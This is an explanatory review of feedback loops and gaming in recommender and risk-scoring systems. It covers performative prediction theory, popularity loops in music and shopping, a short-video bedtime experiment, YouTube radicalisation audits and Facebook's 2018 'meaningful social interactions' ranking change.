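# Feedback loops and incentive gaming in recommender and risk-scoring systems

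## How a system changes the behaviour it learns from

A recommender system is software that chooses or orders items for a person, usually by predicting how that person will respond. Video sites, online shops, news feeds and music services use them. A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person, loan, place or transaction is to have a bad outcome, and somebody uses it to decide, for example, whether to grant a loan or block a card payment. Both kinds of system learn from records of what people did and influence what people do next. A system's errors can therefore affect the data it later learns from, and people who understand the process can exploit it.

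Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes the structure that most such systems share. The developer starts with past cases, each with recorded features and a label. Features are known facts, such as income or the number of open credit lines. The label is the outcome the model learns to predict, such as default or repayment. The developer fits a function to these cases and uses it to predict the outcomes of new ones. A decision rule then turns each prediction into an action. The simplest rule is a threshold, such as a lender refusing everyone whose predicted risk is above a set level.

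In a recommender system, the features are typically a person's history and the properties of the available items. The label is usually engagement, meaning recorded responses such as clicks, plays, comments, shares and time spent. The decision is which items to show and in what order. Like a refused loan, this decision can have serious consequences. Baumann notes that recommenders also determine who sees which job advertisements and housing offers.

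Tastes and economies change, so operators retrain their models on newer data. Those data were produced while the previous model was already ranking what users saw and refusing loans. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a study built on a field experiment, describes how a recommender's outputs shape what users do, which then becomes training data for the next update. A feedback loop is a cycle like this, in which a model's outputs change the data later used to train or evaluate it.

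### Four routes into the data

A system records responses only to what it showed. If an online bookshop's front page has room for twenty titles, the shop's log fills with clicks on those twenty. A novel that the model ranked five-thousandth gets no clicks, and nobody can tell from the log whether readers didn't want it or never saw it. When the shop retrains the model, the novel looks unpopular and drops further in the ranking. Lenders have the same gap in their records, because they learn whether approved applicants repaid but not whether rejected applicants would have. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels.

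A prediction can also be self-fulfilling. In a review of the theory of how predictions affect outcomes, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the example of a video site. If the model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the site displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Traffic forecasts tend to have the opposite effect. When a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up, making the prediction wrong.

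People also adjust to the rule. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes a family that learns that a model predicting students' success gives weight to the number of books in the household. The family buys books, which changes the measure but not what it stood for, a home that values learning. This is gaming, an instance of Goodhart's law, the economists' maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. But not every adjustment is gaming. A borrower who pays off a credit card before applying for a mortgage improves the score and probably lowers the underlying risk too. The theory of decision rules that people adjust to is called strategic classification.

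Finally, an adversary can insert false behaviour. For example, a marketplace seller pays a bot operator to click on the seller's own listing ten thousand times, and the log then contains ten thousand clicks that look like interest from shoppers but aren't. Other cases can be hard to classify. Baumann's dissertation proposes that listeners on music services coordinate their behaviour so that the recommender promotes emerging artists. These listeners are real people with real accounts, but they act partly to change what the model recommends.

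Feedback loops can lead a bookshop to hide a novel from readers, or a video site to confirm its own predictions, without anyone intending harm. They need only honest behaviour and routine retraining. Gaming requires a motive, but often an innocent one, such as a family's wish to get a child into university by buying books, and of these examples only the bot operator's requires deception.

Gaming becomes self-reinforcing when the person who games the system can produce the label and a favourable decision generates more favourable data. The marketplace seller's false clicks are themselves the label, so the retrained model predicts that shoppers want the product and ranks it higher. Real shoppers then click on it because it is at the top, and the seller can stop paying for bots. Where the label is a later outcome that the person doesn't control, each act of gaming tends to be a one-off. If a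 loan applicant overstates his income and then defaults, the lender loses money, but the records show a default by someone with a high declared income, so the next model gives declared income a little less weight. That correction falls partly on honest high earners, whose income now counts for less. Retraining may also start a new round of gaming by shifting weight to another feature that people can change.

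### Performative prediction

The idea that a forecast can alter its target is much older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that changed the outcome, and that such forecasting was therefore impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, found a partial answer. Let R(p) be the outcome after a forecaster publishes prediction p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the line where outcome equals prediction at least once, so at least one prediction comes true even though publishing it changes the outcome.

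Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, carried this reasoning into machine learning and gave the field its name. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that define it, and D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that appears once the operator puts that model to use. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts a case z. The performative risk of the model is its average loss on the data that it induces:

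PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

The parameter θ appears in both the loss and the distribution in this definition, which causes most of the difficulty. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss of all models on D(θ), the data it has produced. An operator who retrains a stable model on those data gets the same model back. In general, neither property implies the other.

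Stability is also much easier to verify. The operator collects current data, fits the best model to them and checks whether it beats the model already in use. Verifying optimality would require the data that other models would have produced, which nobody has. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, because the operator's data never contradict the model, even if a better one exists.

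They also split the performative risk into two parts. Suppose that model φ is in use and the operator considers replacing it with θ. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))],

where Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on distribution D. The first term is small if θ fits the world as it is, which is learning in the usual sense. The bracket is negative if the switch to θ moves people towards behaviour that θ predicts more easily. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering. A platform can thus lower its prediction error by understanding its users better or by making them more predictable, and the error figure looks the same either way.

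Retraining, in this framework, is the procedure of deploying a model, collecting the data that result, fitting the best model to those data, deploying that one and so on. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε measures how strongly the world reacts to the model. If the parameters of two models lie a distance d apart, the distributions they induce differ by at most ε times d. The difference is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is probability mass times the distance it moves. The strong convexity γ describes how steeply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and so how firmly a given set of data determines the best model. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change, and so how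 strongly a shift in the data can affect the fitted model. In each round, the distance to the stable model shrinks to at most εβ/γ times its previous value, so a few rounds are enough if the world reacts weakly.

For each assumption, Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which retraining never settles because that assumption fails. In their simplest example, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is one half or more, and 1 whenever it is less. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A traffic forecast would do the same if drivers avoided a road whenever it predicted a jam and crowded onto it whenever it predicted an empty road. Because the outcome jumps when the prediction crosses one half, the 1954 argument does not apply, and no stable prediction exists.

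### A lender that raises its own default rate

Perdomo and colleagues introduce the subject with a bank that estimates an applicant has an elevated risk of default and charges a high interest rate to cover it, which makes default more likely. A calculation shows how this effect develops when the bank repeatedly updates its predictions. Suppose a group of similar borrowers would default at a rate of 0.10 without a surcharge. Suppose also that the surcharge rises with the predicted default rate p, making the true default rate 0.10 + εp. The bank first predicts 0.10, based on records from before the surcharge. After each round, it sets its prediction to the default rate it has just observed.

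| Round | Prediction (ε = 0.5) | Observed default (ε = 0.5) | Prediction (ε = 1.2) | Observed default (ε = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.220 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.175 | 0.220 | 0.364 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.188 | 0.364 | 0.537 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.537 | 0.744 |
| 5 | 0.194 | 0.197 | 0.744 | 0.993 |

With ε = 0.5, the prediction moves half of the remaining distance to 0.20 in each round. It stops changing at 0.20 because 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. With ε = 1.2, each correction leads to a larger one, and the default rate rises until nearly everyone defaults. Both results agree with the theorem. If the bank measures its loss by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the limit γ/β is 1, and ε is below it in the first case and above it in the second. Strictly speaking, the second case also ends at a prediction that comes true, namely that all borrowers will default. Grunberg,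 Modigliani and Simon showed that a self-consistent forecast exists, but not that it is desirable.

The slower case is more instructive for an auditor because the model is accurate at 0.20 even though it has doubled the default rate. It predicts that one borrower in five will default, and one in five does, so it will pass any test that compares predictions with outcomes, this year and next. Accuracy alone cannot reveal the loop because it doesn't show how these borrowers would have fared at the ordinary interest rate, which no borrower in the data paid. To find out, the bank would need a holdout, a small, randomly chosen share of borrowers whom it charges the ordinary rate whatever the model predicts. About one in ten of them would default.

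Retraining also fails to find the model with the lowest error. With ε = 0.5 and squared error, the performative risk is 0.10 + 0.3p, where p is the predicted default rate. The risk is 0.16 at the stable prediction of 0.20, but its minimum is 0.10, at a prediction of zero. A bank that predicted no defaults would add no surcharge and would see a default rate of 0.10. Its prediction would be ten percentage points too low, but its average error would be lower than at the stable prediction because outcomes vary less when defaults are rarer. The bank could not stay there by retraining, since the next fit would raise the prediction to 0.10 and later fits would move it back towards 0.20.

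The optimal model can be worse than the stable one for the people it scores. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) adapts an example from Perdomo and colleagues in which applicants come in two types, X = +1 and X = −1. An applicant repays with probability ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the original difference between the types, and the lender predicts ½ + θX. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model correctly predicts repayment rates of 75% and 25%. The optimal model predicts 83% and 17%, while the true rates under it are about 77% and 23%. It exaggerates the difference between the types and thereby widens it, because more lopsided outcomes are easier to predict. This benefits the operator at the expense of the weaker applicants. Performative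 optimality concerns only the operator's loss function, whatever that happens to be. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes the related criticism that this line of theory solves the problem of a learner who wants a good predictor but leaves open how an outsider could bound the damage.

Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues consider a lender that discloses one model to applicants, who adjust to it, and uses another to decide. They prove that a lender can reach a lower risk by choosing the two models separately than by using the one it discloses. The result is mathematical and does not show that any bank does this, but it means that operators as well as applicants have an incentive to exploit the loop.

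### Loops, gaming and ordinary drift

Operators usually notice these effects as drift, a change over time in a model's inputs or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Most drift has causes unrelated to the model, such as a recession that raises defaults or an ageing population that changes who arrives at a hospital. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a survey of 84 works, separates this external drift from drift caused by the model's own deployment. It divides model-induced drift into changes in the inputs alone and changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. A triage system causes the first kind if it alters which patients come to the hospital without changing what their symptoms indicate. A model that flags patients at high risk of readmission causes the second kind if the hospital gives those patients extra care, because patients with the same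 features then stay well more often.

Feedback loops and drift can also occur separately. Once the lender's prediction has reached 0.20, its data stops changing from quarter to quarter, so a drift statistic stays flat while the loop operates at full strength. Gaming may show up as drift when many people start at once, but it may go undetected if they were already gaming the system when the operator collected the first training data.

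Fybish and Susnjak describe a detection method that attributes drift to the model or to outside factors, but it requires the operator to misclassify some incoming cases on purpose. That may be infeasible or unethical in a hospital or a bank. Holdouts are open to a similar objection, because some patients go without an intervention that the model would have recommended.

The same survey reports a finer classification from *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan and colleagues, 2023), which sorts loops by where a decision re-enters the system. In a sampling loop, decisions change the size of each group in the data, and in extreme cases a group disappears. In an individual loop, a decision changes a person's own characteristics. In a feature loop, a decision changes the recorded value of an input, which leads to a new decision that changes the value again. In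 a model loop, earlier decisions determine which cases enter the training data, as with lenders who observe only the loans they approved. In an outcome loop, the decision changes the label itself, as with the lender who raises interest rates. In an adversarial loop, people respond to decisions in ways that favour themselves. Much of this behaviour is less hostile than the name suggests. Fybish and Susnjak's example is a patient who exaggerates symptoms to get follow-up care.

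Several of these loops can run in one system at the same time. Pagan and colleagues find, from a qualitative analysis and a simulated recommender, that loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce a bias. A loop's effect on the operator's figures depends on the direction of the error. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a model that estimates a patient's chance of dying. If a mistakenly high estimate leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies, the prediction counts as correct, and retraining raises the estimate for similar patients. The readmission model errs in the opposite direction. Extra care prevents the readmission, retraining on that result lowers the risk estimate for similar patients, and the next one may not get the care.

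### How far the theory has met deployed systems

Work since 2020 has broadened the conditions under which retraining is known to converge. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from several earlier rounds, not only the latest. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes that the population responds to a model's predictions instead of its internal parameters, which makes a similar result possible for neural networks. However, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues cite work by Kabra and Patel showing that under simple and realistic shifts, retraining can settle far from the optimum or fail to settle at all, particularly when data are limited.

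Tests on working systems are scarce. Kehrenberg and colleagues, whose survey covers the field's first five years, know of no study that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. An operator who tried would learn D(θ) only for the few models deployed, would have to keep the same model architecture throughout, and might find it very expensive or unethical. Most experiments are therefore semi-synthetic, meaning that researchers add an assumed reaction to a real but static data set. Perdomo and colleagues did this with a public set of credit records. They assumed that applicants change features such as the number of open credit lines to lower their predicted risk, with a penalty that grows with the square of the change, and that these changes do not affect actual defaults. Such a simulation can show whether retraining converges under the assumed reaction, but not whether borrowers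 react that way.

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an exception, in which a prediction changes the outcome but not the features. For example, some US school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then spend more on them, which can affect whether they graduate but not their earlier grades. Researchers studying this setting do not have to wait for people to change their features, and the survey cites two studies that use real data, though the data is not public in either case.

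The basic theory also assumes that people have finished reacting before the operator retrains. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that this is plausible for traffic, which may settle within hours of a change in route advice. Loan applicants may need years to work out how a scoring model treats them, and the lender may then wait years more to see who defaults. The theory further assumes that people respond to the model's exact parameters, whereas most borrowers see only a decision or a score. For credit, the retraining condition is therefore more useful as an explanation of what makes a loop dangerous (a strong reaction combined with a model that follows the latest data closely) than as a test that a bank could run on its own loan book.

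## Popularity loops in shops, music and video

Loops are easier to study in recommendation than in lending, because a click follows a recommendation within seconds while a default may take years. One of the most studied loops makes popular items more popular, even when nobody games the system. It starts from exposure bias, as in the bookshop whose log doesn't show whether customers didn't want a novel or never saw it. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, distinguish this from position bias, the extra attention that items near the top of a list receive regardless of relevance. A system that ranks items by past clicks combines the two biases, because it gives the top places to items that already have clicks, and those places bring them more clicks.

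### Two equally good songs

Suppose a music service carries two songs that listeners would like equally well. After 100 plays, one song has 52 and the other has 48. The difference is noise, since a fair coin tossed 100 times splits at least that unevenly about three times in four. But the service ranks songs by plays, so it puts the leader in the top slot, which draws 70 of every 100 plays whichever song is there. After the next 100 plays, the leader has 122 of 200, or 61%, and after another 100 it has 192 of 300, or 64%. After n rounds of 100 plays in the top slot, its share is 0.70 − 0.18/(n + 1), which keeps rising towards 70%.

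The 70% share comes from the slot, and the other song would have ended up with it if it had been ahead at the start. This does not show up in the service's records, because the leader does get more plays in every round, just as the bank's borrowers in the earlier example did default at the predicted rate. Five fake plays at the start would have given the trailing song the lead and, eventually, the 70% share. De Pasquale and colleagues note that such rewards for early engagement help to explain why click farms exist.

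The service could discover the error by assigning the top slot at random. Each song would then draw about 50 of every 100 plays, and the leader's share would drift back from 52% to 51% and then towards 50%. Once the service knew what share of plays each slot draws, it could also correct its old records, because 70 plays in a slot that draws 70% and 30 plays in a slot that draws 30% are equally good results. But it can only learn those shares by moving songs between slots, which a strict ranking by plays never does.

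Better prediction would not remove the problem. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that ranking concentrates attention even when the scores are perfectly accurate. If one song were only slightly better than another, a correct ranking would still create a gap of 40 plays in every 100 between them.

### The Music Lab experiments

In a real chart, nobody can see what would have happened if a different song had taken an early lead. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this by running the same market several times. Their website, the Music Lab, let 14,341 participants listen to unfamiliar songs and download them. Some participants had no information about other people's choices. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds" with the same songs, where they saw how many times earlier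 participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

Stronger social influence made success both more unequal and harder to predict. The best songs seldom failed and the worst seldom succeeded, but almost any other result was possible. In the example of the two equally good songs, quality favors neither, so the early plays alone decide which becomes more popular.

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, then deliberately inverted the songs' true popularity, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits, and let 12,207 participants listen and download. The false popularity of most songs became real over time, but the inversion was not self-fulfilling for the market as a whole, which suggests that listeners' own judgement partly limited the effect.

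Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalyzed the Music Lab data and separated the decision to try a song from the decision to download it. Download counts and songs' positions on the page affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. If this holds elsewhere, a service that ranks songs by downloads per listener should have a much weaker feedback loop than one that ranks them by total downloads. Ranking by downloads per listener helps less where a service plays the next item automatically, because the listener no longer chooses what to try.

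People may also correct false unpopularity more readily than false popularity. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on a website similar to Reddit. The researchers took more than 100,000 new comments and gave some an artificial upvote and others an artificial downvote. Comments with a false upvote attracted more upvotes than untouched comments. Comments with a false downvote attracted more downvotes but also more upvotes, and the net effect did not differ significantly from zero.

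Because participants differed only in what they saw, these experiments can show that visible popularity causes later popularity. The Music Lab had no recommender that learned from each person's history, and its participants did not know the songs. It therefore gives little indication of how strong the effect is on a service where people already have favourite artists and each sees a different list.

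### Simulated shoppers and listeners

Simulations include a recommender that learns, which the Music Lab lacked, but their listeners are invented. An influential early example is Chaney and colleagues (2018), which *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* cites for the view that recommenders narrow people's interests and favour blockbusters. In that view, both individuals and the market lose variety.

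In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated the loop using the purchase histories of Amazon customers. They found that it broadened what individuals bought, mainly among medium and heavy buyers, while concentrating total demand on fewer items. Suppose ten shoppers spend equal amounts, each on a different kind of tea, and a recommender then persuades all of them to spend half their money on coffee. Every basket now holds two products instead of one, but coffee has half the market, where previously no product had more than a tenth.

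Four months later, much the same team reconsidered the finding about individuals in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). They used data on 1,021 Amazon customers and on 366 users of Last.fm, a site that records what people listen to. They trained eight kinds of recommender on the first months of real data and then simulated two years. On each simulated day, a user made as many choices as the real user had made that day. The user picked from a list of twenty recommended items with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise from a personal set that was 40% generally popular items, 40% items from the user's own history and 20% new, random items. The researchers retrained the recommender every month and tested adoption rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100%.

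The study measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when a few items take nearly everything. At the end of the two years, individual listening on Last.fm was much more even at high adoption rates with every recommender. The concentration of individual purchases on Amazon changed little. Total demand on Amazon became more concentrated. With one recommender, SpectralCF, the coefficient for total demand rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. When adoption of SpectralCF went from 20% to 80%, purchases of coffee rose by 36% and purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%. Three of the recommenders more than doubled the average overlap between two customers' purchases. The corresponding changes on Last.fm were mild, and its top tracks gained plays almost entirely from people who already listened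 to them.

Barlacchi and colleagues also followed each simulation month by month and found that individual consumption became steadily less diverse at every adoption rate. Greater use of recommendations raised the starting level of diversity but did not stop the decline. The researchers conclude that the diversity found in the end-point comparison is illusory and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what each person consumes.

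The simulation does not fully support that conclusion. The decline also appeared at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody picked anything from the recommended list, so the recommender could not have caused it in that case. A likelier cause is the rule for independent choices, which draws 40% of a user's options from that user's own past. The concentration of demand on Amazon is better evidence that recommendations have an effect, because it initially rose faster when adoption was higher.

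The individual measure also needs care because it records how evenly people divide their attention among the items they have consumed but ignores how many items those are. Someone who plays three artists ten times each gets a perfect score. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge such a case on Last.fm, where SpectralCF made listening more even by redistributing plays among familiar artists, with no real exploration.

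Recommenders built on language models add new errors to the cycle. In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) ran three such systems through five rounds of retraining on data about films, books and local businesses. One used a language model to invent interactions with items that nobody had tried, another used it to write profiles of users and items, and the third let it choose the recommendations. The researchers compared the popularity of the recommended items with that of the items people had really chosen. The systems with invented interactions and written profiles favoured popular items more strongly from the first round. The system in which the model chose directly did not, possibly because about 4% of the films, 7% of the books and 13% of the businesses it recommended did not exist. The tilt towards popular items grew over the five rounds.

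Retraining did not remove the factual errors either. On the film data, the model guessed users' occupations wrongly 93% of the time, and the error rate was still above 93% after repeated rounds. It often labelled users as film critics, an occupation nobody in the data had. However, the main runs assume that people consume everything the system recommends, which Park and colleagues describe as a stress test rather than a realistic deployment. The runs also used GPT-4o and OPT-6.7B, both old models by 2026, so the error rates may not apply to current systems.

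In a simulation, researchers can run two years of retraining quickly and change one setting while holding the others fixed, which no shop would let an outsider do. The results depend on how the simulated people choose. Barlacchi and colleagues cite research in which a different model of choice significantly changed the predicted diversity. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) replaces formulas for choice with language-model agents that have personas and memories. These agents may behave more plausibly, but researchers still have to show that the agents choose as people do.

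### A bedtime campaign that increased late-night viewing

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. The platform wanted to discourage late-night viewing, so 28 celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers to go to sleep. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform boosted these clips for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a fixed amount to the clips' ranking scores until one of them appeared in a user's feed. Each user therefore received at most one boosted clip, while the average feed holds about 400 videos a day.

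The researchers analysed 100,000 users from each of the treatment and control groups. About 18% of the treatment group received a clip during the campaign, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group and total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include treatment users who never received a clip. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Total use remained up to 1% higher for six weeks, after which no difference was detectable.

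The researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who received a clip because of the campaign. This probably overstates the change, because the baseline average includes people who never open the app at night, while only people watching between 1 and 5 a.m. could receive a boosted clip.

The proposed explanation is exposure bias within each person's feed. The recommender had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users who would have enjoyed them, so those users generated no data that could correct it. The campaign put these neglected videos in front of people, and their responses entered the training data. Randomly assigning the top slot would have the same effect for the two songs.

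Feeds remained changed after the boost ended. Over the following eight weeks, the share of games in recommendations rose from 3.9% to about 4.1%, a relative increase of 3.9%. Anime and celebrity entertainment also gained, while books and current affairs lost ground. The categories that gained most were those that fans of celebrity videos had already tended to see. Users also became more likely to watch what the platform recommended, but this increase was spread across nearly all categories and showed no significant link to celebrity content, which counts against the alternative explanation that the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrities. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not change.

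This makes learning by the recommender plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the feeds and did not observe the model. Games gained considerably more than celebrity entertainment, which is odd if the system had learned that users liked celebrities. The system also considers the time of day, so people who stayed up later may simply have received more of what suits night-time viewers. The researchers expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates match this, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The measured effects are also conservative, because the platform trains its models on everyone's behaviour and the campaign may have altered the control group's recommendations too.

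Because the trial was randomised, it still gives strong evidence that the campaign increased the viewing it was meant to reduce, whatever the mechanism. A platform should also keep its comparison group after a trial ends, since a test that stopped on May 6 would have missed eight weeks of additional late-night use.

### What YouTube audits measure

Critics of YouTube have feared a more specific loop, usually called a "rabbit hole", in which the recommender follows each political video with a more extreme one. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) traces an early version of the argument to Zeynep Tufekci, who suggested in 2018 that the site promoted increasingly extreme material to keep people watching. A large audit later found chains of recommendations that led to extremist channels. But Ledwich and Zaitsev found in 2019 that the algorithm favoured mainstream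 media, and other researchers found that people reached extreme videos mostly through subscriptions and links from other sites. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) describes the evidence as inconclusive.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each method leaves out. Studies of viewing histories don't record what YouTube offered people, and audits with automated accounts, or bots, don't show what a person would have watched without those offers. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined the two methods. It used the real histories of 125 people from a US panel, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos,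 while the other three followed recommendations. Of those three, one chose the top item in the sidebar, one chose a random sidebar item and one chose a random item from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the person had chosen. The difference was small for centrists and larger for people who watched more far-right material. It did not change meaningfully as the sequence went on. In another experiment, bots switched from a far-right viewer's history to a moderate one. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90.

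This is good evidence against the idea that the recommender pushes passive viewers towards extremes. It is weaker evidence about slow changes in taste, because the viewing histories used to represent people's own preferences came from users who had already been using YouTube, with its recommendations, for some time. If years of recommendations had shaped their tastes, the method would count those tastes as their own preferences. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also note that they studied only desktop viewing and compressed months of activity into two or three days.

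The newest audit, *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026), examined what YouTube recommends to visitors with no viewing history. During the 2022 French presidential campaign, bots ran more than 12,000 sessions, each starting with a random video from the French "National News" section and letting autoplay choose the next four. Independent creators and politically engaged videos were disproportionately visible compared with established journalism, and press and radio outlets were especially underrepresented. Among political figures, those on the far left and far right received a disproportionate share of the recommendations, and later steps in a session did not correct the imbalance.

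Figeac and colleagues describe this as a bias in the platform itself, independent of what users prefer. The visitors had no history, so their own preferences could not have shaped the recommendations, but the viewing habits of millions of other people may have. The imbalance could therefore be a popularity loop like the one in the two-song example, or it could reflect a genuinely larger audience for politicians at the extremes during the campaign. Using bots only to record recommendations cannot distinguish between these explanations.

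The two results are compatible, because YouTube could show a new visitor an unusually large number of politicians from the extremes and still offer a committed partisan milder videos than that person would choose. The difference in method also matters, since Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in preliminary tests that recommendations relate differently to viewing history when a bot is logged out. Averages may also obscure what happens to the people of most concern, as heavy viewers of far-right news accounted for only about 1% of the histories in the US sample. Neither audit can test the claims that started the debate, because YouTube changed its recommender substantially in 2019 and outside researchers cannot run the earlier version.

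## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and the producers who adapted to it

After Facebook changed its ranking in January 2018, some publishers and political parties told the company that they had changed what they made in response, whereas the songs in the Music Lab stayed the same whatever their place in the chart. The evidence about Facebook is unusually detailed because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed internal documents to US regulators and Congress in 2021.

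### A new objective for the News Feed

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017, and people wrote fewer posts about their own lives. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a September 2021 Wall Street Journal report by Hagey and Horwitz, describes a fear inside the company that users might eventually leave. Facebook's teams never established the cause of the decline, but they suspected that video and other professionally made content was part of it.

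The company responded with a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, which gives points to each response a post receives. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article on the disclosed documents, that Facebook built the first version in just over a month at the end of 2017. When chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced the change in January 2018, he presented it as a way to improve users' well-being and said he expected them to spend less time on the site. Adam Mosseri, then in charge of the News Feed, warned that more posts from friends would leave less room for publishers and businesses (Nieman Lab, 2018).

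At launch, a like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text, was worth 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30, and a comment qualified if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Replies to event invitations earned 15 points according to Metz and up to 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

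To choose the weights, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments to estimate how much likes, comments and reactions encouraged people to write more posts. These methods make sense for posts between friends, but the same weights also helped rank newspaper articles and political parties' attacks on their opponents, and the methods don't establish whether readers benefit from seeing those.

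### Why the quarrel wins

Suppose two posts each reach 1,000 of their authors' friends. One is a photo of a new playground, which people like. The other is a complaint about parking charges, which starts an argument.

| Response | Points each | Playground: responses | Playground: points | Parking: responses | Parking: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 300 | 300 | 40 | 40 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 150 |
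| Reshare without text | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2 | 60 | 20 | 600 |
| Total | | 312 | 410 | 100 | 840 |

The playground photo gets three times as many responses as the complaint but half the points. The formula gives an insult of five words or more the same points as a kind remark of that length. Even if Facebook gave no points for emoji reactions, the complaint would still outscore the photo, 690 to 360, because most of the complaint's points come from comments.

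The News Feed has to rank a post before a given viewer has responded to it, so it relies on a prediction of that response. Mosseri said at the time that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends. With the numbers above, a model that used the average response of the first thousand viewers to predict the next viewer's would give the photo 0.41 points and the complaint 0.84. The real system combined many more signals.

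The multiplier for closeness reduces the advantage of public quarrels over private news. If the people arguing about parking were all strangers to each other and to the author, the complaint would earn 252 points and rank below a friend's photo. But the multiplier does not help a calm public page outrank an angry one, because it applies equally to both. Publishers had also just lost much of their space in the feed, which gave them more reason to seek the responses with the highest weights.

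### What publishers and parties told Facebook

Producers add a step to the popularity loop by changing what they post. A page's manager sees which posts spread and makes more like them, so the ranking model then learns from responses to a different mix of posts. If a party replaces most of its policy posts with attacks, followers who came for the policies may leave, and those who stay may ignore the few remaining policy posts. The next model would correctly predict a poor response to such posts and rank them lower, giving the party another reason to stop writing them. Facebook's documents record producers' accounts of changing their posts, but the effect on later models is an inference from how such systems learn.

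In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list of remarks it attributed to nearly all white people. Readers shared the list 13,000 times and left 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. News videos and articles about self-care and animals had trouble reaching an audience. Peretti told Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

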